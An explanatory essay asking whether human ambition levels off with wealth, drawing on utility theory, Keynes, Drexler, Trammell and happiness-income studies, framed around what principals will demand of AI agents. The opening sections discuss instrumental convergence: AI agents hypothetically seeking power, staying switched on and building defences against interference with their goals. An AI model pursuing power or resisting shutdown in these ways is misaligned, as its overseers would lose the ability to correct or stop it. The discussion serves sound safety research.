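# Whether human ambition levels off: wealth, status and the demands people place on AI agents

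## The argument that ambition levels off, and the terms it needs

Whether human wants come to an end is an old question in economics and moral philosophy. It now also matters in the study of artificial intelligence, because people hand goals to AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps with some independence. An agent's principal is the person who sets its goals and on whose behalf it acts. Suppose one principal asks an agent to book a fortnight's holiday in Portugal for under £2,000, and another asks the same agent to make him the richest person in his industry. The first job ends when the agent has booked the flights and the hotel, but the second has no end point, because the target moves whenever a rival does well, and even after the agent has put its principal in front, it has to defend his lead.

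### Why open-ended goals worry AI researchers

Much of the concern about advanced AI is about goals with no finishing point. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard reason for it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), and called it the instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate aims help with a very wide range of final goals in a very wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Staying in operation is one such aim, since an agent can't achieve its goal if someone has switched it off. Money, information and influence are others, which later writers have grouped together as power. An agent booking a holiday needs a budget and a payment card, but an agent with the task of making its principal the richest person in an industry could use more capital and influence even after every success.

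The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) put this idea into decision theory in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* His agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events towards one of a finite set of outcomes. It always takes the branch with the highest expected utility, where utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, he draws those numbers at random, favouring no outcome in advance. A branch that keeps open every option on another branch and adds some more can never be the worse choice, whatever the agent values, and this is the simplest form of the pull towards power. But often each of two branches contains options that the other lacks, and Tarsney concluded that nobody can then rank them by power without knowing something about the agent's goals. He expects the idea to predict behaviour best for agents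 with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

An agent may also not pursue something that would be useful to it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money would help with many of his own goals, but he still wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An argument that the usefulness of power leads to catastrophe has to show that AI agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, and he finds that the leading arguments don't show this. He also asked the language model GPT-4o what it would do if its sole aim were to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it refused to consider giving people tumours to speed up the research. A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what an agent would do with real tools, but the bank example doesn't depend on it.

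Another reply accepts that open-ended goals give an agent reason to seek power, but denies that this applies to most agents. Many useful jobs take limited time and effort and involve only a small part of the world, so extra power adds almost nothing to them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known pessimists about AI, dispute even this in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an online supplement to their book. They imagine an agent that cares only about painting one particular car red. It can never be completely certain that the car is red, so it can always put a little more effort into making sure, and then it can build defences so that nobody ever paints the car blue. Adding more goals does not help, in their view, because a single goal that can never be fully satisfied makes the whole set insatiable.

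The red car causes trouble only if the agent tries to maximize its probability of success. An agent instructed to stop at 95% confidence would leave the car alone, provided that its designers could make it follow that instruction reliably. So whether limited tasks produce limited agents depends partly on engineering.

Even if engineers build agents that each do their task and stop, pressure for more can still come from the principal, who can set a larger task as soon as the last one ends. A man who wants to be the richest person in his industry can work towards that through ten thousand limited tasks, each of which the agent completes and drops. Bostrom made the related point that if designers can reliably give an agent the goals they choose, we can predict what it will do by asking who will build it and what they will want. This leaves open whether the people who direct AI agents want less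 as they get more.

### The two arguments

The optimistic answer starts from the familiar economic idea that an extra pound matters less to a rich person than to a poor one.

1. Wealth has diminishing marginal utility: each further pound adds less value than the one before.
2. So people's goals level off as they get richer.
3. So the people who direct AI agents will ask for limited things.
4. So open-ended demand on AI agents is exceptional.

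In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) assume premise 1 for most actors and find it plausible for power as well. They suggest that most people would rather have guaranteed power over one life, their own, than a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of none. Both options give power over one life on average, so preferring the safe one suggests that further lives count for less. It may also suggest that people do not see their own life as interchangeable with a stranger's. The claim is about typical individuals, and the people who end up directing very large numbers of agents may not be typical.

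The opposing argument starts from what people want wealth for.

1. People want relative position: to have more, or to stand higher, than the people they compare themselves with.
2. No amount of growth can supply relative position to everyone, since one person moves up only when another moves down.
3. So demand does not end, however rich people become.

Both opening premises could be true. Another million might add almost nothing to a person's comfort but still determine whether he outranks his neighbour. In that case, his reasons for wanting money would change as he got richer, but he would not necessarily want less of it. The two arguments conflict only later, over whether people stop wanting more.

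### What "enough" can mean

Phrases like "level off" and "have enough" can describe several conditions, and the optimistic argument is more convincing for some than for others.

*Satiation* is the state in which more of a good adds no value. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of oxygen. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but once she can breathe normally, she has no interest in stockpiling ever more canisters.

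*Diminishing marginal utility* means only that each further unit of a good adds less value than the one before. A concert-goer might get one unit of value from her first concert, half a unit from her second, a third of a unit from her third, and so on. Her total would pass 10 units after roughly 12,000 concerts and, with enough concerts, would pass any number. Another concert always adds some value, but she will more and more often prefer to sleep, have dinner or save the price of the ticket.

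*Bounded utility* is utility that never exceeds some ceiling, though it may keep rising towards it. If the first concert instead gives the concert-goer half a unit, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on, her total approaches one but never reaches it. After ten concerts she has 99.9% of the utility that concerts can give her. An eleventh would still add something, so she has not reached satiation, but she would give up very little to hear it.

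Premise 1 of the optimistic argument is true of her under either set of numbers. The step to premise 2 looks much safer with the halving numbers, because almost all the benefit comes early. The argument therefore depends heavily on how fast marginal utility falls in real people, which economists have tried to measure.

An *open-ended goal* is one that no attainable amount of success completes. The usual example in writing about AI is making as many paperclips as possible, but curing as many sick people as possible is also open-ended. A goal can be open-ended even if utility has a maximum. An agent that wants to be as sure as possible that a car is red never finishes, even though the probability can't exceed one. Similarly, Tarsney's decision trees have finitely many outcomes, so every utility function has a maximum, but extra options are still worth having.

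A *resource-satiable goal* is one that a small share of the available resources can almost fully meet. Bostrom and colleagues imagine using 5% of world output to give every person on Earth $40,000 a year, along with excellent healthcare and entertainment. For the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018, the income alone would cost about $300 trillion a year, nearly four times world output in 2017. In an economy about 75 times larger than 2017's, 5% of output would cover it, so the same goal can become resource-satiable as wealth grows. Growth does not make it easier to become the richest person in an industry, because it enriches rivals too. It also does not determine who gets the remaining 95%. People whose wants are already met will not compete hard for it, so the competition will be mainly among people who want more.

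Most people have wants of several of these kinds at once, and satisfying some of them changes how much the others matter. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026), a post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, compares an AI system's unintended but easily satisfied preferences to hunger. Almost anyone will lie, cheat or steal if that is the only way to eat, and hunger is easy to satisfy, so stable societies try to make sure that people can eat without doing those things. The post proposes treating these AI preferences in the same way. A known weakness of the proposal is that if 90% of a system's motives were easy to satisfy and 10% were ambitious, satisfying the easy ones would leave ambition driving nearly everything the system did. Something similar could happen to a person or a country as it gets rich.

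### Absolute needs and needs for superiority

The British economist John Maynard Keynes gave the dispute its first clear statement in his essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He wrote it during the Depression to persuade readers that the slump was obscuring a long rise in wealth. He predicted that the standard of life in progressive countries would be between four and eight times as high in a hundred years, which requires growth of only about 1.4% to 2.1% a year. He then asked whether people that rich would have what they needed.

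Keynes answered by dividing needs into absolute needs, which people feel whatever the situation of others, and relative needs, which they feel only if satisfying them "lifts us above, makes us feel superior to, our fellows". He conceded that relative needs may be insatiable, since they rise with the general level. But he thought absolute needs might soon be satisfied to the point where people would prefer to give their energies to non-economic purposes. He concluded that without important wars or a large increase in population, humanity could solve its economic problem, or come within sight of doing so, in a century. He thus granted the pessimist's main premise, that some needs may be insatiable, but set it aside without saying how much of human striving he thought those needs accounted for.

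Aristotle held that acquiring what a household needs has a limit, as the tools of any craft do, but that acquiring money through trade has none. He thought people pile up money endlessly because their desires are unlimited.

The 1930 essay is best known for forecasting a fifteen-hour week, but people often misremember what the forecast was for. Keynes thought that people bred to work would be miserable without any, and that sharing out what remained in three-hour shifts would keep them contented. He did not mean that a rich society would still require fifteen hours of labour from each person. On either reading, the forecast has done badly. A commentator writing for Project Syndicate in the early 2010s observed that developed countries were by then about as rich as Keynes had expected, but that most people in work still averaged 40 hours a week, and that hours had not fallen since the early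 1980s. His hundred years run until 2030, but so large a gap will not close by then. The long hours alone do not show why people work them. People may be working for rank, for housing and healthcare that they still cannot easily afford, out of habit, or because they like their jobs.

Keynes also described a sort of person who fits neither of his two classes. He expected some people to go on blindly pursuing wealth out of "purposiveness", a concern with the remote results of their actions that crowds out any enjoyment of the present. In his illustration, such a man does not love his cat but his cat's kittens, and then only the kittens' kittens, and so on forever. He needs no rival to keep him pursuing wealth. Keynes thought this man was chasing a delusive immortality, and hoped that everyone else would stop applauding him.

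Yet near the end of the essay, Keynes allowed that the same motive could be respectable, since people who no longer have good reason to seek more wealth for themselves may still have good reason to seek it for others. A principal with every comfort might still want his agents to wipe out malaria, and then the next disease. Keynes was forecasting the habits of ordinary people, so he could treat the few who kept striving as a curiosity. With AI agents, though, a few principals could direct a great deal of work, so how much work they direct matters as much as how many of them there are.

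## How diminishing marginal utility limits what people ask for

Both of the concert-goer's sets of numbers gave her diminishing returns, but her total had a ceiling under one of them and none under the other. Economists usually cover both cases with a single formula. If c is what a person consumes in a year, her utility is

u(c) = c^(1−η)/(1−η)

except at η = 1, where the formula would divide by zero and economists use the natural logarithm, ln c, instead. The number η (eta) sets how fast extra consumption loses its value. Marginal utility is c^(−η), so a 1% rise in consumption lowers it by about η%. At η = 1, someone who consumes $100,000 a year gets a tenth as much from an extra dollar as someone who consumes $10,000. At η = 2, she gets a hundredth as much.

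When η is 1 or less, utility has no upper limit. When η is 1, for example, utility is ln c, and every doubling of consumption adds the same 0.69 units, whether from one loaf to two or from a million dollars to two million. When η is above 1, utility has a ceiling. The formula then gives negative numbers that rise towards zero, but only the differences between them matter. But marginal utility, c^(−η), stays above zero however large c becomes, so a person with this utility function never reaches satiation, whatever her η.

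The ceiling can also be too far away to matter. At η = 2, a person whose consumption grows a hundredfold closes 99% of the gap between her present utility and the ceiling. At η = 1.26, closing the same share of the gap would require her consumption to grow about 49 million times.

### How economists estimate η

One way to estimate η is to compare people's household incomes with how they rate their happiness or satisfaction with life. Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2007) did this in *The Marginal Utility of Income*, using about 212,000 answers from six surveys that together covered more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005. They adjusted for age, sex, education, marital status, employment and country. The best-fitting η ranged from 1.19 to 1.34 across the six surveys, with a combined estimate of 1.26 and a 95% confidence interval of 1.16 to 1.37. These values are close, given that the surveys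 were in many languages and worded their questions differently.

The method assumes that a step from 5 to 6 on the scale represents as much extra happiness as a step from 8 to 9. If people squeeze their answers together near the top, income will seem to lose value faster than it does. Layard and colleagues found some sign of this in a German survey that questioned the same people every year. After the researchers adjusted for changes in circumstances, people's answers fluctuated less in happy periods than in unhappy ones. When the researchers treated this as squeezing and corrected for it, the estimate fell only to 1.24. The correction also assumes that happy people's real feelings fluctuate as much as anyone else's.

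Other economists estimate η from people's behaviour, most often from how they save. When interest rates rise, a saver can have more later by spending less now. If her marginal utility falls fast, she will dislike spending little one year and a lot the next, so the higher rate will hardly change her plans. A more recent meta-analysis pooled 158 American and British studies, most of them of this kind, and got a mean of 1.61 with a 95% confidence interval of 1.18 to 2.05. But the estimates varied widely. About one in seven of those based on saving behaviour were negative, which would mean that people value an extra dollar more as they get richer, and about a quarter were above 5.

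Attitudes to risk should also reveal η, because someone whose marginal utility falls fast loses more utility from losing $1,000 than she gains from winning $1,000. These estimates vary even more. In the studies that Layard and colleagues cite, game-show contestants were almost indifferent to risk, which puts η near zero, while people's insurance purchases implied an η above 10. η would have to be 30 or higher to explain why investors accept such low returns on bonds when shares pay so much more. These numbers probably don't all measure the same thing. An insurance buyer may misjudge the odds or dread a loss for its own sake, and an economist who fits the formula to her choices will count all of that as η. Layard and colleagues also point out that people choose by how they expect to feel, and that these forecasts are often wrong.

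So a value between about 1.2 and 1.6 is reasonable for people on ordinary incomes, but it is less certain than the confidence intervals suggest. Hammitt (2026), in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, argues that every method needs strong assumptions that its users do not always recognise. There is also almost no evidence about the rich. Layard and colleagues left out the people with the most unusually high or low incomes, and according to an article from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2025), academics know little about marginal utility outside incomes of roughly $14,000 to $140,000. Applying an η of 1.26 to anyone rich enough to direct thousands of AI agents is therefore an extrapolation.

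η also doesn't have to be the same at every level of wealth. *All About Concave and Convex Agents*, an online essay on decision theory, explains that returns diminish because people take the best opportunities first, and those run out. Its author guesses that the utility curve may straighten at the very top, once people have seen to their own surroundings and mostly want to change things beyond them. If so, η would drop towards zero for the people economists know least about.

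### When a person stops asking

Diminishing returns limit demand only because getting things costs something. Suppose that each unit of some good costs a person a constant amount k in effort, attention or risk. She keeps asking for more while the next unit is worth more than k, and stops when the two are equal, at x^(−η) = k. Solving for x gives the amount at which she stops:

x = k^(−1/η)

If k starts at 1, she wants one unit. The table shows her demand after k falls, as a multiple of her original demand, and her total effort, which is k times x.

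| η | Demand after k falls tenfold | Demand after k falls a thousandfold | Total effort after k falls tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times | 100% of before |
| 1.26 | 6.2 times | 240 times | 62% |
| 1.61 | 4.2 times | 73 times | 42% |
| 2 | 3.2 times | 32 times | 32% |
| Already satiated | unchanged | unchanged | 10% |

A higher η makes demand respond less to a fall in cost, but in the first four rows demand still grows without limit as k approaches zero. This holds both at η = 2, where utility has a ceiling, and at η = 1, where it has none. A person near the ceiling gains very little from another unit, but she will still take it if it costs her less than she gains. The satiated person in the last row is the only one whose demand does not rise as k falls.

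The last column gives more support to the optimist's view, because above η = 1 people put less total effort into getting things as things become easier to get, even though they end up with more. Demand therefore levels off when measured by how busy people are, but grows when measured by how much work they set in motion.

The same rule applies to paid work. If hourly pay rises fivefold, each unit of consumption takes a fifth as much effort. Suppose a person works 48 hours a week and finds each hour equally tiresome. At η = 1, she still works 48 hours and consumes five times as much. At η = 1.26, she consumes 3.6 times as much and cuts her week to about 34 hours. She would cut it to Keynes's fifteen hours only if η were about 3.6, well above the averages from both surveys and saving. Economists can infer η from the hours people work. If hours stay flat while pay rises, that suggests an η near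 1. But hours may also stay flat because employers set them, and then the estimate won't show how fast extra income loses its value.

Applying this rule to AI agents is complicated because the estimates of η are for income as a whole, and the value of any one purchase usually falls much faster. Someone who has booked a fortnight in Portugal has no use for a second booking for the same fortnight, however cheap it is. Extra money loses value more slowly because its owner can spend it on something else. Similarly, extra work from an AI agent loses value quickly if the agent can do only one job, and more slowly if it can do many kinds of work.

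The other complication is that k may stop falling. Suppose a lawyer spends ten minutes on each case summary, nine preparing it and one reading it. If an agent takes over the preparation, her time per summary falls tenfold and, at η = 1.26, she wants 6.2 times as many summaries. After that, a faster or cheaper agent doesn't increase her demand, because she still spends a minute reading each summary. Her demand will rise again only if she lets another agent do the reading, or stops checking. So diminishing returns slow the growth of demand, and a principal's limited attention may hold it in place for a while, but neither caps demand if k keeps falling.

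### Whether abundance makes people less greedy

A more ambitious hope is that great wealth would make people less inclined to fight over who gets it. Bostrom and colleagues give one reason, which applies only while people don't know who will win. Someone with an even chance of ending up with one unit of wealth or a hundred gets 50.5 units on average, but she would swap the gamble for a guaranteed 10 at η = 1, about 5 at η = 1.26, and about 2 at η = 2. Most people should therefore welcome a scheme that shares some of the gains from very advanced AI while nobody knows who will build it, or where. The winner will lose this reason to share once she knows she has won, so the scheme would have to bind her in advance.

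They argue that weakly held values, like the guaranteed income, become cheaper to satisfy as the economy grows. In their example, a planner who cares mainly about cheap meat, and only slightly about animals, allows factory farming while her country is poor and discourages it once the country is rich enough. They conclude that in a very rich world, how generous the powerful are matters less than whether they are generous at all. This argument holds for values that compete with stronger ones only for resources, so growth would not help the animals if the planner liked factory farming for its own sake.

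Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, addresses greed more directly in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. He imagines two parties dividing a fixed stock of resources, so that whatever one gains, the other loses, and then supposes that the stock grows a thousandfold. Drexler argues that, from the parties' starting point, 90% of the enlarged stock looks little better than 50%. Each party should then care much more about ensuring the growth happens than about getting the bigger share.

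He illustrates this with log utility (η = 1), which supports only part of his argument. A party that raises its share from 50% to 90% has 1.8 times as much and gains ln 1.8 = 0.59, both before and after the growth. The reward for greed therefore shrinks only relative to the total gain. After the stock grows a thousandfold, an equal share is already worth ln 1,000 = 6.9 more than the party has today, and seizing the larger share adds about 8.5% to that gain. If the stock had grown by only half, an equal share would be worth ln 1.5 = 0.41 more, and greed would more than double the gain.

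With a higher η, the reward for greed does shrink as people get richer. A thousandfold increase in wealth reduces it by a factor of 1,000^(η−1). At η = 2, that factor is exactly 1,000, and the reward falls from 0.89 to 0.00089. At the survey estimate of 1.26, the factor is only about six. So even if people's utility has a ceiling, they may still have about a sixth of the original reward for greed after becoming a thousand times richer.

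What a party could lose by grabbing matters more. If a failed grab leads to a war that wipes out all the growth and leaves the party where it began, then at η = 1 the grab is worth trying only when the chance of failure is below 7.8%. The limit falls to 2.7% at η = 1.26 and 0.04% at η = 2. This supports Drexler, who stresses that conflict could destroy far more than a larger share is worth. But if the loser keeps 10% of the stock and the winner takes 90%, a party with an equal share and η = 1 would risk the struggle at any chance of failure below 27%. This limit also depends on η, but for any fixed η it is the same before and after the growth, because multiplying every outcome by a thousand doesn't change which gambles the party prefers. Abundance therefore discourages a grab only when the fight would endanger the abundance itself.

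Drexler answers the difficulty with log utility in a footnote. He compares the prospect of $200,000 a year for someone who now receives $100,000 with a choice between $100 million and $200 million. Log utility values the two doublings equally, but he says most people would care far more about the first. He concludes that people judge outcomes from where they stand now, and that a utility function that ignores this will give misleading results over such a wide range of wealth. An η above 1 would explain the same preference without that assumption, since at η = 1.26 the second doubling is worth about a sixth of the first.

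A bigger problem with his reply is that it requires the parties to settle everything in one decision, before the growth. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, and if they come one after another, the parties can reopen the question after each. Someone who has grown used to $100 million may then look at $200 million much as he once looked at $200,000. Drexler partly concedes the problem, accepting that a series of small decisions is different from a single large one. So his argument works best for a binding agreement made early, which is also when the insurance scheme would appeal to most people. It gives much less reason to expect people who are already rich to stop wanting a larger share.

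### New goods

So far, we have treated consumption as a single quantity, as if getting richer meant having more of the same goods. The economist Philip Trammell thinks this is a serious mistake. In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, he imagines the Golden Horde, a successor state to Genghis Khan's empire, as a society whose only consumer good is the horse. Its economists would find that each extra horse adds less utility than the last, and that total utility approaches a ceiling. But a middle-class American today seems to be better off than anyone could be with even an infinite number of horses and nothing else. No amount of money that could only be spent on horses would be equivalent to her income, so the two cannot be points on the same utility curve.

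Trammell imagines that everybody in the Horde has a million horses, and compares a person of middling rank there with a person of middling rank in the United States. If only one man had a million horses, he might feel like Genghis Khan, and that could make up for the lack of medicine. Trammell argues that this pleasure would come from having more horses than everyone else, so he excludes it by giving everybody the same number. His intuition is that the American is still better off, and most readers will probably share it.

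His model spreads a person's spending c evenly over N products, so she consumes c/N of each. Each product gives her utility according to the usual formula with η above 1, so the utility from each has a ceiling. Her marginal utility is (c/N)^(−η). If her spending doubles and the range of products stays the same, an extra dollar loses value as before. If the range doubles too, she consumes the same amount of each product, and an extra dollar is worth as much as it was before the doubling. The ceiling on her total utility rises in proportion to N. A product counts towards N only if it offers something that more of the old products could not, so a double-sized loaf of bread does not count.

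With this added to the stopping rule, a person who faces the same cost k for every product stops at a total of N × k^(−1/η). If k falls tenfold at η = 1.26 while the range of products doubles, she wants 12.4 times as much as before, instead of 6.2 times. For a principal, a new kind of task that agents become able to do is like a new product. The thousandth summary may be worth almost nothing to the lawyer, but the first contract negotiation that an agent can handle well could be worth a lot.

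The model may also explain part of the disagreement over η. People act as though marginal utility falls steeply when they choose between shares and bonds, but as though it hardly falls when they save for a future in which they expect to be richer. Trammell suggests that both could be right, because a sudden fortune today would have to be spent on today's products, whereas savings will buy things that do not exist yet. If spending grows by 2% a year and the range of products by 1%, an economist who estimates η from long-run interest rates and ignores the new products will get half the true figure. Trammell does not claim that this is the whole explanation. People may also save because they expect to develop expensive habits or to have richer neighbours to keep up with.

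This matters for the optimistic argument because many forecasts assume that people will turn away from consumption as they grow richer. The abstract of Trammell's paper on the subject, quoted in *Growth models and new goods* (2023) on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, claims that standard growth models overstate how far this will happen. *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026) uses books as an example. Anyone can open as many free copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, but nobody wants a thousand. Readers are satiated with copies of Chaucer and have moved their spending to new books.

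The benefit people get from new goods is much harder to measure. *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) tries to estimate it from how much money people accept in return for small risks of death, which partly reflects how much they value the rest of their lives. By this method, Americans' lifetime utility may have risen more than fivefold since 1940, whereas applying a fixed utility function to consumption growth gives only about a doubling. New and better goods could explain the gap, but the estimate depends heavily on the interest rate used. Trammell and Jones report that if the right rate were four percentage points above that on short-term US government debt, lifetime utility would have fallen by more than half.

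Historically, new goods seem to have slowed the decline in marginal utility without stopping it. For marginal utility to stay constant, the range of really different products would have to grow as fast as spending. Some very rich people may be close to the limit of what money can do for them at present. Trammell and Jones suggest that the marginal utility of spending may be near zero for Bill Gates or Jeff Bezos. They also mention the banker Nathan Rothschild, who had an enormous fortune and died of an infection in 1836. Another million pounds would have done almost nothing for him that year, but he would surely have paid many millions for a course of antibiotics.

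## Whether happiness and wants level off as people get richer

Economists use utility functions both to describe how much better off extra money makes people and to predict how hard people will try to get it. But people may keep chasing money that no longer makes them happier, or stop thinking about getting richer even though they would enjoy it. How much a principal asks of his agents depends directly on what he still wants, and only indirectly on whether getting it makes him happy. Researchers have much better data on happiness than on wants, however, so people who argue that the rich eventually have enough often rely on happiness data.

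### The plateau at $75,000

The best-known claim that money stops helping comes from *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being* (2010), by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton. They used more than 450,000 answers to a daily Gallup survey of Americans in 2008 and 2009. For life evaluation, people placed their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life, to 10, the best. For emotional well-being, they answered yes or no when asked whether they had felt happiness, enjoyment, worry, sadness and other emotions during much of the previous day.

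Ladder scores kept rising with income, even into the top bracket of over $120,000 a year. People in that bracket placed themselves about 0.23 of a step higher than people in the $90,000 to $120,000 bracket, but the two groups' feelings on the previous day were statistically indistinguishable. Kahneman and Deaton inferred that emotional well-being rises with income only up to around $75,000, which falls in the next bracket down. About a third of American households had incomes above that at the time.

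*Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (Killingsworth, 2021) reported no plateau. Killingsworth signalled people on their smartphones at random moments and asked "How do you feel right now?" He collected 1,725,994 answers from 33,391 employed American adults, on a continuous scale from "Very bad" to "Very good". Well-being rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of household income, and the slope was nearly the same up to $80,000 (0.109) as above it (0.110).

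Killingsworth suspected that the plateau in earlier studies came mainly from their yes-or-no questions. In those studies, well over 80% of the answers from people with higher incomes were already at the highest possible level of positive feeling, so those people could not report feeling any better. On his own scale, only 5.5% of answers were at the top. Life evaluation was less disputed, because *Subjective Well‐Being and Income* (Stevenson and Wolfers, 2013) and other work had already found that it rises with log income without levelling off.

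His study also has weaknesses. The participants were not a representative sample, and only 1.2% had household incomes above $500,000, so it provides little evidence about the very rich. The findings on daily feelings also depend a good deal on the method. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness, but Are Richer People Less Happy* lists several analyses of the American Time Use Survey, and one of a German household panel, that found no relationship between income and daily happiness.

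Kahneman and Killingsworth then worked on their disagreement together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. In *Income and emotional well-being*, Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) went back to the smartphone data, ranked the people in each income band from least happy to happiest, and measured how happiness at each rank changed as income rose. At the middle rank, it rose steadily with log income. At the 15th percentile, which has 15% of people below it, the slope was 1.90 up to $100,000 and 0.34 above, too small to distinguish from zero. At the 85th percentile, happiness rose faster above $100,000 than below.

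They argue that both earlier papers were partly right. Happiness plateaus only for the unhappiest 15% to 20%, perhaps because money can't relieve the miseries that remain at $100,000 (they mention heartbreak, bereavement and clinical depression). The Gallup questions could distinguish miserable people from the rest but not contented people from delighted ones, so Kahneman and Deaton mistook a plateau in unhappiness for one in happiness.

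Even the smaller plateau is doubtful. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, points out that the three researchers took the $100,000 threshold from the earlier study instead of estimating it, and fitted separate lines on either side that did not have to meet. In their fitted model, the happiness of the least happy 15% jumps at $100,000, which nobody had predicted or explained. When Arslan fitted a model without fixing its shape in advance, a curve did not clearly fit better than a straight line. Any flattening may have started only above $200,000, where there are few people. He had only aggregated data, because the individual smartphone answers had not been released, and his estimates are too uncertain to rule out a plateau.

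Rohrer and Wenz (2024), in *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers’ conclusions*, object to talk of an "unhappy group" because the people at the 15th percentile of happiness on $50,000 are not the same people as those at the 15th percentile on $200,000. Comparing them shows what a raise does for an unhappy person only if people keep their place in the happiness ranking as their incomes change. Many people's places would probably change, because money solves some people's problems and not others'.

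Happiness rises only weakly with income, and little evidence still supports the popular claim that for most people it levels off at $75,000. In the smartphone data, the correlation between happiness and log income is 0.09, and the median person in a household on $250,000 is only about five points happier, on a 100-point scale, than the median person in a household on $15,000. In the Gallup data, a fourfold difference in income mattered less than a third as much as having had a headache.

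### What a straight line against log income means

The straight line implies that each further dollar does less good than the last, although reports that happiness "keeps rising" can suggest otherwise. Its horizontal axis shows the logarithm of income, so equal distances along it represent equal ratios of income. Killingsworth gives the example that households on $20,000 and $60,000 should differ in well-being by as much as households on $60,000 and $180,000. Both steps triple income, but the second takes three times as many dollars, so the average dollar in it does a third as much good. This pattern corresponds to an η of 1.

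Kahneman and Deaton warn of the reverse mistake. Plotting the same data against income in plain dollars turns the line into a curve that climbs steeply and then looks almost flat, because each doubling of income takes up twice as much of the axis as the one before. The curve never becomes flat, but many people have read curves like it as proof that money stops mattering at some point.

Going from $15,000 to $250,000 a year takes about four doublings of income and goes with about five more points of happiness, or roughly 1.2 points per doubling. If that rate held at higher incomes, a household on $50,000 would need another $50,000 a year to gain 1.2 points, and a household on $5 million would need another $5 million. An extra $50,000 a year would add less than a fiftieth of a point for the household on $5 million. The rate can't hold for ever, because the scale stops at 100, but there may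 be nobody rich enough to reach 100 through income alone.

### The happiness of millionaires

The early evidence on the very rich was thin. *Happiness of the Very Wealthy* (Diener, Horwitz and Emmons, 1985), the first study of its kind, compared 49 people from the Forbes list of the wealthiest Americans, each worth more than $125 million, with 62 people picked from telephone directories in the same areas. These were the people who replied out of 100 contacted in each group. The rich were only modestly happier on average, and some were unhappy. None of the rich respondents considered money a major source of happiness.

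*The Amount and Source of Millionaires’ Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness* (Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues, 2018) used much larger samples, from two surveys that a research firm had carried out in 17 countries for a financial institution. The first survey covered 2,129 people with a net worth of at least $1.5 million. People with $3 million to $7.9 million were no more satisfied with life than people with $1.5 million to $2.9 million. People with $8 million or more were slightly more satisfied, although the difference for those above $15 million could easily have been due to chance. Average satisfaction in the four wealth bands ranged only from 5.79 to 5.97 on a scale of 1 to 7.

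In the second survey, 2,026 people with at least $1 million rated their happiness from 1 to 10. The averages ranged from 7.72 to 8.03 across wealth bands, and only those with more than $10 million were reliably happier than those in the lowest band. In both surveys, people who had earned their money were a little happier than people who had inherited it or married into it.

So within each of these groups, large differences in wealth go with small differences in happiness. But *Money and Happiness* (Killingsworth, 2024) found large differences in happiness between wealthy people and ordinary Americans. It compared 33,269 American adults with a wide range of incomes to two wealthy samples, of 49 and 2,129 people, who had answered a nearly identical question. The wealthy groups were substantially happier than people earning more than $500,000 a year, and the gap between the wealthy and people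 on middle incomes was nearly three times the gap between people on middle and low incomes. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires*, Killingsworth concludes that if money stops making a difference at some point, that point is probably much higher than researchers used to think.

He published this paper himself, without a journal's review. Different organisations recruited its two wealthy samples, the 49 people from the Forbes list and the 2,129 millionaires of the first commercial survey, decades apart. Only about a quarter of the millionaires lived in the United States. Wealth is also different from income, and more than a third of the millionaires reported personal incomes below $50,000 a year. If they help to lift the wealthy group above Americans who earn more than $500,000, money can hardly be the whole reason. Some of the gap may come from age, country of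 residence, or who agrees to fill in a survey for a bank.

The millionaires answered a question about satisfaction with their lives, and Kahneman and Deaton never claimed that life satisfaction levels off. The 2024 paper gives some reason to think that it keeps rising among the very rich, though by how much is uncertain. The paper doesn't extend the smartphone results, which are about how people feel from moment to moment.

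### Whether the money causes the happiness

All of these studies compare different people at one time, and richer people may be happier for reasons other than money. Happiness may itself raise income. Donnelly and colleagues note that happier people are more likely to finish college, get promoted and later earn more. Good health and an even temper may also make people both richer and happier. When Killingsworth adjusted his smartphone results for age, sex, marriage and education, most of the association between income and happiness remained, but those adjustments don't remove the influence of health or temperament.

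Some of his other results are open to the same two readings. People's sense of control over their lives could statistically account for 74% of the link between income and well-being. Money may give people control, which makes them happier, but people who take charge of their lives may also earn more. The link between income and well-being was more than four times as steep among people who rated money as important to them as among people who did not. Believing that money mattered went with greater happiness among high earners and less happiness among low earners.

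Lottery wins should be better evidence, because chance decides who gets the money. Donnelly and colleagues describe two early studies. One compared 22 winners, whose prizes averaged about $480,000, with other people from the same areas. The winners were no happier and took less pleasure in ordinary things like watching television or seeing friends. The other study followed 137 people whose prizes averaged about $200,000. They were under more mental stress in the year they won, but slightly better off psychologically two years later. Twenty-two people are too few to detect an effect as small as the one in the smartphone data, and neither study included more than a handful of very large prizes.

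### How standards follow income

The usual explanation for the weak link is that people get used to what they have. Suppose a family has an income of $50,000 a year and thinks it would need $60,000 to live comfortably, so its income is a sixth below its standard. Then a promotion raises its income to $75,000, a quarter above the standard, and the family is delighted. Over the next few years, the family moves to a better area, starts eating out regularly, and makes friends who live the same way. The income it considers comfortable rises to $90,000. Its actual income is again a sixth below its standard, and the family feels as short of money as it did before the promotion.

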